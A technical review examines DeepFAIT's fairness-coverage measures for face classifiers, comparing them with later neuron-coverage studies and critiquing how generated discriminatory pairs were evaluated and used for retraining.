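To test whether the measures are related to fairness, Zhang and colleagues used the 40 altered copies of the celebrity network mentioned earlier. They had made ten copies by each of four methods: adding random noise to the weights, shuffling weights, switching neurons, and inverting activations. The copies were 94.00% to 97.28% accurate. Their fairness scores, the share of original gender pairs to which a copy gave the same name, ranged from 64.37% to 89.10%.

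For each copy, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 fair pairs at random and computed their coverage in FC7. Across the 40 copies, fairer ones tended to have higher coverage on the three layer measures (correlations with the fairness score of at least 0.85) and lower coverage on the two distances (correlations of −0.69 and −0.90).

Zhang and colleagues argue that the positive correlations arise because a fairer network can tolerate larger internal differences without changing the label, and the negative ones because a fair network has smaller differences between neurons' outputs. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first requires fairer networks to have larger differences and the second requires smaller ones.

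Measuring coverage only on fair pairs may also explain the positive correlations. A copy with a score of 64% loses more than a third of its pairs, probably those with the most drastic edits. A copy with a score of 89% keeps most of those pairs, so its fair pairs are more varied and would reach more bins even if the two copies processed every image in the same way. This wouldn't explain the negative correlations for the distances, which may come from the alterations to the copies. Noise in the weights, for example, could increase the differences between activations and make the labels less stable.

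The 40 copies are also not fully independent, because they all come from one network. If each kind of alteration has its own typical effect on both coverage and fairness, the study has closer to four data points than 40. The copies became less fair because someone damaged them, whereas a real classifier might become less fair by learning from biased photographs.

Even if the correlations hold up, they don't show whether a suite with higher coverage will expose more discrimination in a given classifier, which is what a tester wants to know. The study varied the classifier and kept the size and type of the suite the same. The correlations also run in both directions, so whether high coverage is good or bad depends on the measure. For a given classifier, adding varied pairs will tend to raise all five measures.

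### The dispute over neuron coverage

DeepFAIT's measures adapt an idea that had already been questioned when Zhang and colleagues published them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that tests with high coverage probably found faults because they came from searches designed to fool the network, not because of their coverage. Adversarial examples appeared throughout the finely divided space that such measures define, while natural images were sparse in it.

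Three larger studies reached similar conclusions using different methods. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), was the first, and appeared at a conference in 2020. All four DeepFAIT authors contributed to it. The study trained 25 networks on digits or small colour pictures, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks. It then compared eight coverage measures with how well each network resisted small, deliberate changes to its input.

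Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with one measure of robustness and no significant correlation with another. Increases in coverage after retraining were not associated with increases in robustness either. Dong and colleagues suggest that the coverage measures may be too weak to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones, since a few inputs can produce high neuron coverage.

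The 40-network study also compares coverage across networks, but its correlations are far stronger. Measuring pairs may be better than measuring single images. But Dong and colleagues used four families of networks and found that some correlations changed with the architecture, which is a reason not to rely on results from 40 copies of one network.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, asked whether retraining on tests with higher coverage makes a network steadily better at resisting attacks. They found no such steady relation across eight networks and three datasets. Coverage-guided generators also usually made larger and more visible changes to images than gradient-based attacks did. Retraining on coverage-guided images helped against the same kind of change, but retraining on either method's images didn't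 help against the other's. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated this work and confirmed that gradient-based testing did better than coverage-guided testing.

Harel-Canada and colleagues came closest to the tester's question, because they varied the test suite. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that favours a more even spread of activations, which raises neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, and checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three respects. Each row of the table covers 64 results.

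| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the predictions spread over the labels | 3 | 21 |

They warn against using neuron coverage (NC) as a goal for generating tests, but add, "we do not claim that NC is useless".

The studies disagree even about code coverage in ordinary software. Yan and colleagues regard its link to software quality as largely established, and ask whether the link carries over to neural networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found code coverage to be a poor guide to how many defects a test suite detects. If that research is right, there was less reason to adapt coverage to neural networks.

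### Newer measures

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted much of this criticism and proposed a replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC). For each layer, NLC measures how widely the neurons' activations vary and how they vary together, without using thresholds or bins. It then adds up the layers' scores.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although no tests were removed. Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting a new test only if it raises the total, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42%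 below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total.

In their view, a coverage measure should never fall when the suite grows, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. DeepFAIT's bins meet all three conditions once the tester has fixed their range. However, the number of bins is arbitrary, because nothing in the method determines which number is right. With 100 bins instead of 1,000, the same pairs would generally cover a larger share of the bins.

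Kim and colleagues also distinguish coverage from the ability to expose faults. A suite of only unusual cases may find many faults and still have low coverage. In one experiment with 101 deliberately faulty networks, the original test images exposed 44, and slightly perturbed versions, chosen to leave the predictions unchanged, exposed 46. They argue that such perturbations are useful because they move images closer to the decision boundary, where a later version of the network may go wrong. Fair pairs that a gradient search has moved towards the boundary without separating their labels could be useful for the same reason.

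### Coverage and discrimination

Two studies from 2024 tested whether coverage is related to fairness. In *An Empirical Study on Correlations Between Deep Neural Network Fairness and Neuron Coverage Criteria*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared seven coverage criteria with six fairness metrics on five networks and nine datasets. They found limited correlation, which weakened further after they applied bias-reduction methods to the networks. They warn testers against "blindly pursuing higher coverage".

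In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen (2024) found more mixed results. They combined three generators (Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG) with five measures on 12 tabular datasets, and compared each measure with the share of generated rows that were discriminatory. Neuron coverage and two "surprise" measures, which compare a test's activations with those from training, were generally helpful. In preliminary tests, guiding the search with such measures improved the discovery of fairness bugs by up to about 20% compared with guiding it by discrimination itself. A plausible reason is that a coverage measure can reward small steps, whereas a row is either discriminatory or not.

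Two other measures, which count activations outside the range seen in training, tended to mislead the search. Du and Chen treated lower values of both as better, so the result seems to mean that discriminatory rows often came with more out-of-range activations. Most correlations were weak when the researchers varied the networks' settings, such as the number of layers, but moderate to strong, whether positive or negative, when they varied the bias in the training data.

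Both studies used general measures designed for single inputs, so they don't show whether DeepFAIT's pair measures work. But they show that a relation found in one setting may disappear or reverse in another, and DeepFAIT's correlation study covers only one network and one attribute. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) is somewhat more favourable to coverage. It examined testing without known correct outputs, as in most pair-based tests, and found some neuron coverage metrics useful for judging how comprehensive a test set is, but not robust enough.

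To evaluate a coverage measure better, Kim and colleagues suggest building test suites that each contain the previous one and comparing how many real or planted faults they expose. For fairness, a researcher could train several age classifiers on photographs with deliberately biased labels, such as higher ages for women. Comparing suites of equal size but different fairness coverage could then show whether coverage helps to find the planted bias, or whether a larger number of pairs works just as well.

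Testers can also measure coverage on the inputs. The survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues describes a method for tabular data that generates rows to cover combinations of field values, then changes the sensitive attribute in each row. Face datasets often have the labels needed to count combinations in a similar way. FairFace records gender and nine age groups, which makes 18 combinations for each race label. A tester could require a minimum number of pairs for each combination. Developers can tell from an empty combination which photographs to collect, but they can't tell this from an empty Tanimoto bin.

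## Coverage of generated pairs compared with original data

Generating discriminatory pairs would be worthwhile for a tester who already has some from a dataset if the generated pairs triggered network behaviour that the dataset's pairs don't. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added discriminatory pairs from different sources to a set of fair pairs and measured how much fairness coverage rose.

The researchers used both of their networks, VGG-16 to name the celebrities in VGGFace and ResNet-50 to sort FairFace photographs into age groups. They tested each network separately for race and gender. In each of the four settings, they drew 10,000 fair pairs from the original data as a baseline. They then added as many as 10,000 discriminatory pairs, which either came from the original data or were produced by gradient search, random generation or Gaussian noise. They measured coverage in the last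 layer before the output and averaged it over five repeats. The table shows selected results as the percentage of bins reached.

| Setting and measure | Fair pairs only | With original pairs | With gradient pairs | With random pairs | With noise pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace gender, Tanimoto | 69.5 | 78.3 | 86.2 | 78.1 | 74.0 |
| VGGFace gender, absolute distance | 31.04 | 40.73 | 37.41 | 39.27 | 39.87 |
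| VGGFace race, cosine | 30.0 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 52.6 | 42.2 |
| VGGFace race, absolute distance | 30.88 | 46.66 | 49.68 | 48.01 | 44.44 |
| FairFace gender, cosine | 27.5 | 46.1 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 35.8 |
| FairFace gender, absolute distance | 32.31 | 45.43 | 81.85 | 37.57 | 37.17 |
| FairFace race, Tanimoto | 20.3 | 22.5 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 24.8 |
| FairFace race, cosine | 32.5 | 46.1 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 40.9 |

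The gradient pairs did best on the age classifier. For the gender classifier, the fair pairs covered 275 of the 1,000 cosine bins. The original discriminatory pairs added 186 bins, and the gradient pairs added 526.

The clearest exceptions are the two distance measures for VGGFace gender. Absolute-distance coverage was 40.73% with the original pairs and 37.41% with the gradient pairs, while relative-distance coverage was 49.21% with the original pairs and 47.78% with the gradient pairs. The gradient pairs had the lowest coverage of the four sets on both measures. Gaussian noise, which uses no information about the network, gave the highest relative-distance coverage, 52.68%.

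### What the tally hides

Five measures in four settings give 20 comparisons between any two sets. Gradient pairs scored higher than original discriminatory pairs in 18 comparisons, higher than noise pairs in 18 and higher than random pairs in 15. But random pairs also scored higher than the original ones in 13 and tied in one, so a tester can often get more coverage than the original data provides without using gradients.

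The results also differ greatly between the two networks, which the tally does not show. On the celebrity network, gradient pairs raised coverage by an average of 15.2 percentage points, random pairs by 14.4 and original pairs by 11.5. On the age classifier, the averages were 33.4, 19.1 and 9.6. These averages are crude because they mix measures with different scales, but they show that nearly all of the gradient method's lead over random generation comes from the age classifier.

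The reason may be the number of labels. The celebrity network has 2,622, so a pair may need only a small push before its labels differ and the search stops. With nine age groups, the search may have to run longer and change the pixels more, which could also push the activations into more unusual bins. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many rounds the searches took, so this is a guess.

The 20 comparisons are also not independent. All five measures in a setting use the same pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found that the three layer measures correlate strongly with one another. Some margins are tiny. On VGGFace race, gradient pairs beat noise pairs on cosine coverage by 42.5% to 42.2%, a difference of three bins. Without the spread across the five repeats, readers cannot tell whether a difference that small is meaningful.

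Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage with DeepImportance, a measure developed by others. It selects the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions, groups their activations into clusters, and counts the combinations of clusters that the images reach. By this measure, random pairs covered more than gradient pairs in all four settings, and gradient pairs covered more than original pairs in only two. The gradient method's advantage therefore depends partly on how DeepFAIT measures coverage.

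Zhang and colleagues consider DeepImportance less sensitive to discriminatory pairs than their own measures, which is true of the age classifier but not of race on the celebrity network. There, gradient pairs raised DeepImportance coverage from 0.78% to 1.35%. This is an increase of about 73%, roughly the same as for relative distance, which rose the most of the five measures in proportion to its baseline. The percentages are small because there are 131,072 possible combinations.

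### Where in the network the gains appear

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for gender in four layers of the celebrity network. The next table gives the percentage points of coverage that 10,000 gradient pairs added to the fair baseline in each layer, starting with the layer nearest the output.

| Layer | Tanimoto | Cosine | Spearman | Absolute distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
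| FC7 | 16.7 | 26.1 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| FC6 | 14.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Conv5_3 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conv4_2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The generated pairs' coverage gains are large in FC7 and almost zero in Conv4_2. Gains from the original discriminatory pairs decline similarly, to between 0 and 3 points in Conv4_2. A tester who measured coverage only in that layer would conclude that neither kind of pair adds much.

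For the gradient pairs, the shared perturbation may be part of the reason. It doesn't change the pixel difference between the two images, so it doesn't change the difference between their inputs to the first layer's neurons either. The perturbation can affect this difference only once the network applies its nonlinear steps, and the effect may build up from layer to layer. The original pairs have no perturbation, so their result must have another explanation. The simplest is that the earlier layers process discriminatory pairs in much the same way as fair ones, and that the two images diverge mainly in the later layers.

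Absolute distance is an exception, with the original pairs giving higher coverage than the gradient pairs in all four layers, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The result in FC7 is therefore unlikely to be a fluke.

### How much the extra pairs alone could explain

Adding pairs never lowers fairness coverage, so a rise above the baseline is weak evidence that the added pairs are special. Adding another 10,000 fair pairs would probably have raised coverage too, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

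The reported figures still put an upper limit on the coverage that extra fair pairs could have achieved. A second random set of 10,000 fair pairs would reach, on average, as many bins as the first, so the two sets together could reach at most twice as many, even with no bins in common. For FairFace gender, that limits cosine coverage to 2 × 27.5% = 55%, but the gradient pairs raised it to 80.1%. The gradient pairs must therefore have reached many bins that ordinary fair pairs rarely or never reach.

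The gradient pairs exceed this limit in six of the 20 comparisons, namely cosine, Spearman and absolute distance for both attributes on FairFace. In the other 14, including all ten on the celebrity network, the limit is too loose to rule out that the extra pairs explain the whole difference in coverage.

A tighter limit is available if the two sets are independent. If one set misses a bin with probability q, both miss it with probability q². Averaged over all the bins, q² is at least the square of the average q, so a set with coverage c can rise on average to at most

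1 − (1 − c)².

For the FairFace example, this gives 1 − 0.725² = 47.4%. The gradient pairs exceed the tighter limit in ten comparisons, eight on FairFace and two on VGGFace. But their Tanimoto coverage on VGGFace gender, one of the gradient method's best-looking results, is 86.2%. This is below the limit of 90.7%, so additional fair pairs might have covered just as much.

#### Sets of different sizes

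Part of the gradient pairs' lead over the original discriminatory pairs may also come from there being more gradient pairs. Where the original data contained fewer than 10,000 discriminatory pairs, Zhang and colleagues used all of them. They confirm that this happened for VGGFace gender, but don't give the number of pairs for any setting.

The sizes of the four sets are not reported, so it is unclear how much of the difference in coverage comes from set size. Successive batches of the same kind of pair find fewer new bins on average, so doubling a set should at most double the bins it adds. For FairFace gender, gradient pairs added 52.6 points of cosine coverage and original pairs added 18.6, a ratio of 2.8. If there were more than about 3,500 original pairs, even 10,000 of them could not have been expected to match the gradient pairs. For Tanimoto coverage on VGGFace gender, the gains were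 16.7 and 8.8 points, which puts the same threshold at about 5,300 original pairs. Publishing the four set sizes would resolve much of this uncertainty without new experiments.

The exceptions for VGGFace gender are more convincing because the original pairs reached more distance bins than the gradient pairs did, even though there were fewer original pairs. Generated pairs may not cover everything the original pairs do, so a tester should keep both.

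The sizes of the random and noise sets are less clear. If each set also has 10,000 pairs, the comparisons use equal numbers of pairs but not equal pixel changes or effort. Random search may need many more attempts to find 10,000 discriminatory pairs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many fair pairs each method tried.

### Perturbation or discrimination

The network gives the two images in a gradient pair different labels, and the search has also altered their pixels. Either difference from the fair baseline could raise coverage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to discrimination and conclude that their measures are "capable for identifying individual discriminatory instances". To separate the two effects, they would have needed a set of perturbed pairs whose two images still received the same label.

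The paper's results suggest that perturbation matters a good deal for coverage. On FairFace race, adding original discriminatory pairs gave a cosine coverage of 46.1%, while adding random ones gave 79.8%. Both sets consist entirely of discriminatory pairs, so the gap must come from the perturbation, the number of pairs, or the kind of pair each method finds.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues on ordinary image classifiers suggests the same thing. They added adversarial perturbations to 1,000 test images without changing the predicted labels, and expected the perturbed images to give less coverage than the full set of 10,000 test images. Only their own measure, NLC, met their requirements for this comparison. They argued that the other measures responded to how different the perturbations had made the images rather than to faults. Kim and colleagues dispute the expected ranking because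 a perturbed image can be new to a network even if its label stays the same. Under either interpretation, images can give high coverage without causing any failures.

The most direct test of this question comes from language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) added various kinds of noise to texts and separated the results that caused a classification error from those that didn't. They applied seven coverage measures to transformer models, including BERT and LLaMA. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the other noisy texts. Ren and colleagues conclude that inputs that cause errors raise coverage mainly because they are new.

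If the same is true of image pairs, perturbed pairs that stayed fair would also show most of the coverage gain from gradient pairs. This may not hold, because DeepFAIT measures differences within pairs, and two images that get different labels must differ somewhere in the network. Ren and colleagues measured coverage on single texts, where an error need not involve a comparable difference.

One experiment on tabular data found the opposite. In their NeuronFair paper, Zheng and colleagues checked which of 24 "biased neurons" in a Census Income network were activated by discriminatory rows from three generators, and which by rows the same generators had altered without success. NeuronFair's discriminatory rows activated all 24, EIDIG's 18 and ADF's 15. The unsuccessful rows activated none.

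This comparison includes the control that DeepFAIT lacks, and the result is very clear. But it comes from one small network and one attribute, and the measure counts strong activations for single rows rather than differences within pairs. NeuronFair's search also targets those same neurons, which gives it an advantage here. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the test on their face detectors, so it is unknown whether images would show as clear a difference.

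### Replications and newer comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a replication of DeepFAIT's coverage comparison, on the original networks or on newer ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues overlook the work in their survey of fairness testing, where they describe test adequacy, the question of when a test suite is good enough, as an open problem that no research they know of has specifically addressed.

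The closest later study is Zheng and colleagues' 2024 work on neuron coverage and fairness. According to Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the study compared the coverage of original inputs with that of inputs that violate fairness, and examined the effect of test suite size. But it used general coverage measures rather than DeepFAIT's, so it isn't a replication.

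Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage and found that DeepFAIT's design is common. Nine studies added error-revealing inputs to an existing suite and checked whether coverage rose. Five others removed the effect of size by replacing some of the suite's inputs with error-revealing ones instead of adding more. In one experiment with suites of equal size, Yan and co-authors (2024) found that surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples. Coverage measures based on neuron outputs, the family that DeepFAIT's measures come from, did not.

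Guo and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Zhou and co-authors that used a pair-like oracle, which expects consistent outputs for an input and its transformed version. Some coverage measures correlated with the rate of violations, but the correlations were unstable across suite sizes, transformations and datasets. This is another reason to vary the number of pairs before interpreting a coverage figure.

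Repeating DeepFAIT's comparison on a newer image classifier would require new choices about which outputs to count as neurons and when to treat a neuron as active. Many recent classifiers are transformers, which have no direct equivalent of FC7. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of a transformer's attention and feed-forward modules as its neurons. Negative attention outputs can still be important, so DeepFAIT's rule that a neuron is active only when its output is above 0 would ignore much of what the network computes.

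### A size-matched test

A researcher could separate the effects of number, perturbation and discrimination by adding equally large groups of pairs to the same baseline:

1. Count the original discriminatory pairs. If there are 3,000, use 3,000 pairs from every group.
2. Start each run with the same 10,000 fair pairs. Add one group at a time: further fair pairs, original discriminatory pairs, gradient pairs that became discriminatory, or gradient-perturbed pairs that stayed fair.
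3. Match the two perturbed groups by round. The search stops when the labels differ, so pairs that never become discriminatory go through all ten rounds and may change more. For each pair that became discriminatory in round 3, include a fair pair as it was after round 3.
4. Repeat the random draws many times and report the spread as well as the average.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the baseline coverage is 69.5%, and it rises to 74% with further fair pairs, 79% with perturbed fair pairs and 80% with gradient pairs that became discriminatory. Of the 10.5-point gain, 4.5 points would come from having more pairs, 5 from the perturbation and only 1 from the difference in labels.

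The researcher should also match the groups on how strongly the attribute transformer changed each face, and could add a group with random pixel changes of the same final size to isolate the effect of the gradients.

This test needs little new material because the search already produces perturbed pairs that stay fair, and Zhang and colleagues have released their code. Most of the extra work would be running the saved pairs through the network and recording their activations.

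## Adding generated pairs to test suites and training data

Developers can keep a discriminatory pair as a test to run on every later version of the classifier, or add it to the training data so that the next version learns to give both images the same label. They shouldn't use the same pair for both, because a classifier trained on a pair may pass it only by having memorised the answer. It is best to divide the starting photographs into a training group and a test group before generating any pairs, since two pairs made from one photograph are nearly the same test.

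### Keeping pairs as tests

A generated pair can go out of date much sooner than a regression test in ordinary software, which stays useful for years because the bug it exposed may come back. The search for a pair stops as soon as the two images fall on different sides of one classifier's decision boundary, and retraining moves that boundary even if the developer changes only the random seed.

A model can pass every stored pair and still discriminate. The linear loan model from earlier adds 0.3 to every man's score. Suppose it approves anyone who scores above 0. In every discriminatory pair, the woman scores between −0.3 and 0 and her male counterpart between 0 and 0.3. If the next version raises all scores by 0.5, the women in the stored pairs score between 0.2 and 0.5 and the men between 0.5 and 0.8, so every pair passes. The model still adds 0.3 for men, but the women it now rejects for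 this reason are those who used to score between −0.8 and −0.5.

A test suite therefore needs a fixed part and a part that developers regenerate for each version. The fixed part should be a random sample of unperturbed pairs, including pairs that currently pass, because the new failures in the loan example all come from pairs that used to pass. For the other part, developers can rerun the gradient search on each new version with the same starting pairs and settings, and compare how many of those pairs the search makes discriminatory.

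With a fixed sample, developers can count both the pairs that a new version fixes and the pairs that it newly fails. Suppose the old version gives different labels to the two images in 1,000 of 10,000 original pairs, and the new version fixes 300 of these but fails on 250 others. The failure rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. If each of the 550 changes were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √550, or about 23. A difference of 50 is modest evidence of a real improvement. A suite that contained only the 1,000 failing pairs would show a 30% improvement because it would not include the 250 new failures.

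The DeepFAIT and NeuronFair studies don't measure how often pairs found on one network also fail on a separately trained one. Developers can check this on their own classifier by running the old pairs through the new version before discarding them. If most still fail, both versions probably share the problem, perhaps because they learned from the same photographs, and the pairs are worth keeping. If few fail, the pairs mainly reflected where the old version's decision boundary happened to be.

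To reproduce a failure months later, a developer needs more than two image files. The suite should store the following with each pair:

- both images exactly as the classifier received them, in a lossless format, because JPEG compression can remove a faint perturbation and rounding to 256 brightness levels can remove a very small one
- the identity of the starting photograph, the version of the attribute transformer, and the direction of the edit
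- the version of the classifier and its preprocessing, such as cropping and resizing
- the search method and its settings, which for DeepFAIT include the step size, the number of rounds and the random seed
- the classifier's probabilities for every label on both images
- the result of any human check of the edit.

The probabilities help separate firm failures from marginal ones. If the classifier's top two labels for an image have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, the result may change when the same network runs on different hardware, because different hardware can round numbers slightly differently.

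### Choosing among thousands of pairs

A search can produce far more pairs than people can review or developers want to train on, so DeepFAIT selects a varied subset. To select n pairs, it computes one of its within-pair similarity measures for every pair, divides the range of values into k equal sections, and draws n/k pairs at random from each. It uses only the three layer measures for this, because the neuron distances give a separate value for every neuron.

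Suppose 1,000 pairs have cosine similarities between 0.5 and 1, and that range is divided into five equal sections. From least to most similar, the sections contain 10, 40, 150, 300 and 500 pairs. A random sample of 50 pairs would include, on average, 0.5 pairs from the first section and 25 from the last. DeepFAIT's method takes ten from each section, so it includes every pair in the first. Developers should check those ten before using them, since some may be garbled faces.

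For human review, severity may matter more than variety. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) take one person's record and create versions that differ only in sensitive attributes. To count the distinct outcomes, they divide the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, into bins of width 0.05 and count the bins the versions' scores fall into. If five versions score 0.12, 0.14, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.59, the count is 3, because the first two scores share a bin and so do the last two.

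The tool HyFair first uses a solver to find a record whose versions get different outcomes, then searches at random for records with higher counts. On one network trained to predict income, it found an average of 2,245 discriminatory records per run, of which only about four had the highest count, 19. A reviewer with little time could start with those.

The number of bins doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.14, 0.16 and 0.21 fall in three bins, while scores of 0.02 and 0.97 fall in only two, although the second set is far more likely to include both a rejection and an approval. Also ranking by the largest gap between scores would catch such cases.

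Akash and colleagues tested HyFair only on tabular data, using 20 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons and two datasets, Census Income and one on bank marketing. The idea could extend to photographs if the attribute transformer can produce many versions of a face, because a tester could then count how many age groups the classifier assigns to them. But each extra edit could introduce a mistake, so a high count might only mean that the transformer handles that face badly. With a single edited version, the count can't exceed 2 and is no use for ranking. A simpler ranking for an age classifier would put a pair labelled "twenties" and "sixties" ahead of one labelled "thirties" and "forties".

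### What retraining achieved

Training on a pair requires a correct label, but testing with it does not. The natural choice is to give both images the label of the starting photograph. Bad edits therefore do more harm in training data, where they can make the classifier worse, than in a test suite, where they cause false alarms that a reviewer can dismiss. For example, if the transformer adds wrinkles whenever it makes a face more masculine, and the age label stays the same, the classifier learns to ignore wrinkles on masculine faces.

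To test retraining on the FairFace age classifier, Zhang and colleagues ran DeepFAIT's gradient search on the training photographs and added 10% of the resulting discriminatory pairs to the training data. They compared choosing that 10% at random with choosing it evenly across the range of cosine similarity, Spearman correlation or the Tanimoto coefficient. They then tested the retrained classifiers on other discriminatory pairs, 5,000 original and 5,000 from each of three generated sets, and averaged the results over five repeats.

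Choosing by cosine similarity worked best, improving fairness by 5.15% for race and 4.08% for gender. Zhang and colleagues introduce these figures with "compare with completely random", so they are most likely margins over random selection rather than the total effect of retraining. Choosing by Spearman correlation also beat random selection, but choosing by the Tanimoto coefficient improved fairness by 1.16% less than random selection for race and 1.73% less for gender. Accuracy fell by at most 1.44%.

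According to Zhang and colleagues, the Tanimoto coefficient did poorly because it depends only on whether each neuron is active, not on how strongly. Sampling evenly may also have given too much weight to badly edited faces. Either way, sampling evenly doesn't help with every measure, and a developer who can't test several measures would lose only a few points by choosing at random.

Zheng and colleagues retrained their two face detectors on the pairs found with NeuronFair, ADF and EIDIG. They then computed a bias score, the area under NeuronFair's curve of within-pair activation differences in the most biased layer. A lower score means that the layer's activations differ less between the two images of a pair. The table gives the score, with the detection rate in brackets.

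| Faces and attribute | Before | After NeuronFair pairs | After ADF pairs | After EIDIG pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 0.3587 (99.83%) | 0.1650 (98.40%) | 0.3328 (97.20%) | 0.3091 (95.40%) |
| CelebA, race | 0.4438 (99.83%) | 0.2501 (98.90%) | 0.4045 (96.50%) | 0.3720 (95.50%) |
| LFW, gender | 0.3910 (99.56%) | 0.1091 (98.90%) | 0.3524 (95.30%) | 0.3678 (92.30%) |
| LFW, race | 0.4251 (99.56%) | 0.2240 (99.10%) | 0.3984 (98.10%) | 0.3933 (96.40%) |

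NeuronFair's pairs reduced the score by about 54% overall, compared with 8% for ADF's and 11% for EIDIG's. They also lowered detection accuracy the least, but it still fell from 99.83% to 98.40%, which raised errors from 17 to 160 in every 10,000 images.

Zheng and colleagues used all the pairs from each method, so the amounts of extra training data differed greatly. For gender on CelebA, NeuronFair generated almost ten times as many pairs as ADF. For race on LFW, however, EIDIG and NeuronFair generated almost equal numbers of pairs, yet EIDIG's pairs lowered the bias score by 0.03 and NeuronFair's lowered it by 0.20. The kind of pair clearly affects the score, as well as the number, so the result depends on whether the score is a good measure of fairness.

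### Whether the retrained classifiers are fairer

NeuronFair's search targets the neurons whose activations differ most within a pair, and the bias score is calculated from the same kind of difference. Training on NeuronFair's pairs may therefore reduce the bias score more than it reduces the detector's unequal treatment of people.

The score can fall even if every label stays the same. In a ReLU network, for example, halving all the hidden activations and doubling the final layer's weights leaves the outputs unchanged but halves the activation differences, which lowers the score. Retraining probably doesn't do exactly this, but it can change the scale of activations.

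On tabular data, Zheng and colleagues compared the score with a direct measure of discrimination, the share of randomly sampled rows that are discriminatory. In each of five settings, the two measures ranked an original network and five retrained versions in the same order. But the score can't be converted into a discrimination rate. A Census Income network had a score of 0.7513 for gender and a discrimination rate of 2.88%, while a credit network had a lower score, 0.6308, and a higher rate, 5.16%. Zheng and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the face detectors, so it is unknown how many fewer discriminatory pairs the retrained detectors would have.

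DeepFAIT's retraining test is more direct because it counts label changes, but it is circular in another way. Three quarters of the test pairs came from generators, and all the test pairs, like the training pairs, used CycleGAN edits. The classifier could improve on such pairs by learning to ignore CycleGAN's traces, which wouldn't help real people. The test also contained only pairs that the original classifier had failed. As in the example of the 1,000 failing pairs, such a test can show improvements but not new failures. Even retraining without any generated pairs would probably fix some of these failures by moving the decision boundary. The comparison between selection methods is less affected, since all four had the same advantage.

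The tabular results avoid part of this problem, because random rows don't come from the search that produced the training cases. When Zheng and colleagues retrained networks on 10% of the cases each method had found, the share of discriminatory random rows fell by an average of 87.24% with NeuronFair, 83.30% with ADF and 81.18% with Aequitas. By this measure, the cases from Aequitas, which doesn't use gradients, worked almost as well as the others. In the extended ADF study, which covered tables and text, Zhang and colleagues reported smaller average reductions of 57.2% and 60.2%.

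Random rows can still miss discrimination that a targeted search would find. Huang and colleagues ran their solver-based tester on networks already retrained on cases from ADF and EIDIG, and it still found violations. Akash and colleagues retrained 18 of their small tabular networks on discriminatory cases and reran their search. The number of cases fell in 12 networks and rose in 6. In one bank marketing network it fell from 1,608 to 264, but the worst case became more severe, with the highest number of distinct outcomes for one person rising from 6 to 9.

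Akash and colleagues think retraining introduces new weaknesses, which would require further rounds of searching and repair. They also tried rules that reject queries from the regions where a network is most erratic. In 67% of cases, adding these rules to the original network was the most effective way to reduce the maximum number of outcomes. But the rules refer to data columns such as weekly working hours, which photographs don't have.

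A stronger test of retraining on photographs would use pairs from a different attribute transformer and include pairs that the original classifier had passed. It would also need a control classifier, retrained for as long on the same number of ordinary photographs. Both classifiers would then undergo a new search, preferably with a method that wasn't used to produce the training pairs.

### Other ways to change the training data

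Developers have many other ways to make a classifier fairer. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 of them on three datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. None of these methods retrains on generated discriminatory pairs, and the study measured group fairness, so its results can't be used to rank them against DeepFAIT. They do show how much results can depend on the dataset and the attribute.

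One of the five measures was the larger of two gaps between groups, one in how often the classifier correctly gives a label and the other in how often it wrongly gives it. Domain-independent training gives each group its own output layer. For gender classification on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, it left a gap of 0.016 between racial groups but 0.810 between age groups. DeepFAIT's retraining results come from one dataset and two attributes, so they may not carry over to other datasets or attributes either.

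Methods that change the training data or the training process did better than methods that adjust a finished classifier. Some of the best results came from undersampling, which discards photographs until all groups are the same size. For hair colour in CelebA, the gap between men and women was 0.048 with undersampling and 0.438 with oversampling, which duplicates photographs from the smaller groups. Undersampling needs no image generator, so it would be a sensible baseline for any study of retraining on generated pairs.

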